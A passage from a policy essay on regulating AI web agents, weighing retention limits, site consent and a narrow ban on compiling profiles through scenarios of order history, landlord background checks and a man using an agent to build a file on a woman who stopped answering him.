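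The retention limit would matter much more for the purchase than a rule on compiling profiles of third parties, which would not affect it. A year of orders can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a religion. A shopper reasonably expects Amazon to know what she bought there, but she may not realise that the company behind her browser has screenshots of her orders.

### Checking a landlord

A woman about to rent a flat might ask her AI agent whether the owner has lost lawsuits against tenants or broken housing rules. The agent would search county deeds, court files and inspection reports, all open to the public. The user's permissions allow this, and they should, because these records exist partly to let people make such checks.

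Site consent works poorly here because the law opened the county's records to everyone. A county may slow down an agent that overloads its server, but it has a much weaker claim than a shop to choose its readers. If its only defence against heavy traffic is a CAPTCHA that blocks all software, the woman loses her agent's help because of someone else's scraper.

A carelessly drafted ban on compiling information would block her too, because the agent is assembling facts about a named man. The ban should therefore exempt information about what someone does in a business or profession, much as Vermont's data broker law does. The agent could then report the man's lawsuits with tenants but not his divorce.

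If the landlord uses the same agent to check the woman, however, the provider might count as a consumer reporting agency, with duties that few agent providers are set up to meet. The provider could argue that it only supplies software and that the landlord makes the report, much as Perplexity said of its shoppers, but regulators have disregarded similar disclaimers from people-search sites. Its argument would be even weaker if it kept the file on her and reused it for the next landlord, which a retention limit would prevent.

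### Building a file on a private person

Suppose a man asks an agent to find out everything it can about a woman who has stopped answering his messages. The agent finds her address in a deed, her employer on a professional profile, and her running route in photographs on a club's website. It also identifies her forum account, which is under another name, from the way she writes. The man has permission to open all of these pages, so a rule that limits the agent to what he may access would allow the entire search.

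The websites are not much better able to notice a problem. Each receives one ordinary visit and has no record of the others, so even an agent that identified itself perfectly would not look suspicious. A retention limit would not help her once the man has the report, although it would stop the provider from giving the same report to someone else.

Only the rule on compiling addresses the harm, and only the agent's provider can see the file being compiled. The rule should be narrow enough for a provider to apply without judging every curious question. It could cover requests that combine a private individual's home or regular movements with other personal details, and requests to link a pseudonymous account to a real name. A user with a recognised reason, such as serving court papers or reporting a story, could be allowed to proceed with a record kept. Some people would lie about their reasons,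 and others would run a downloadable model on their own computers, where no provider can refuse them. The woman would have to rely on stalking and harassment laws for protection from these users. Those laws generally apply only after someone has begun to act on what he found.
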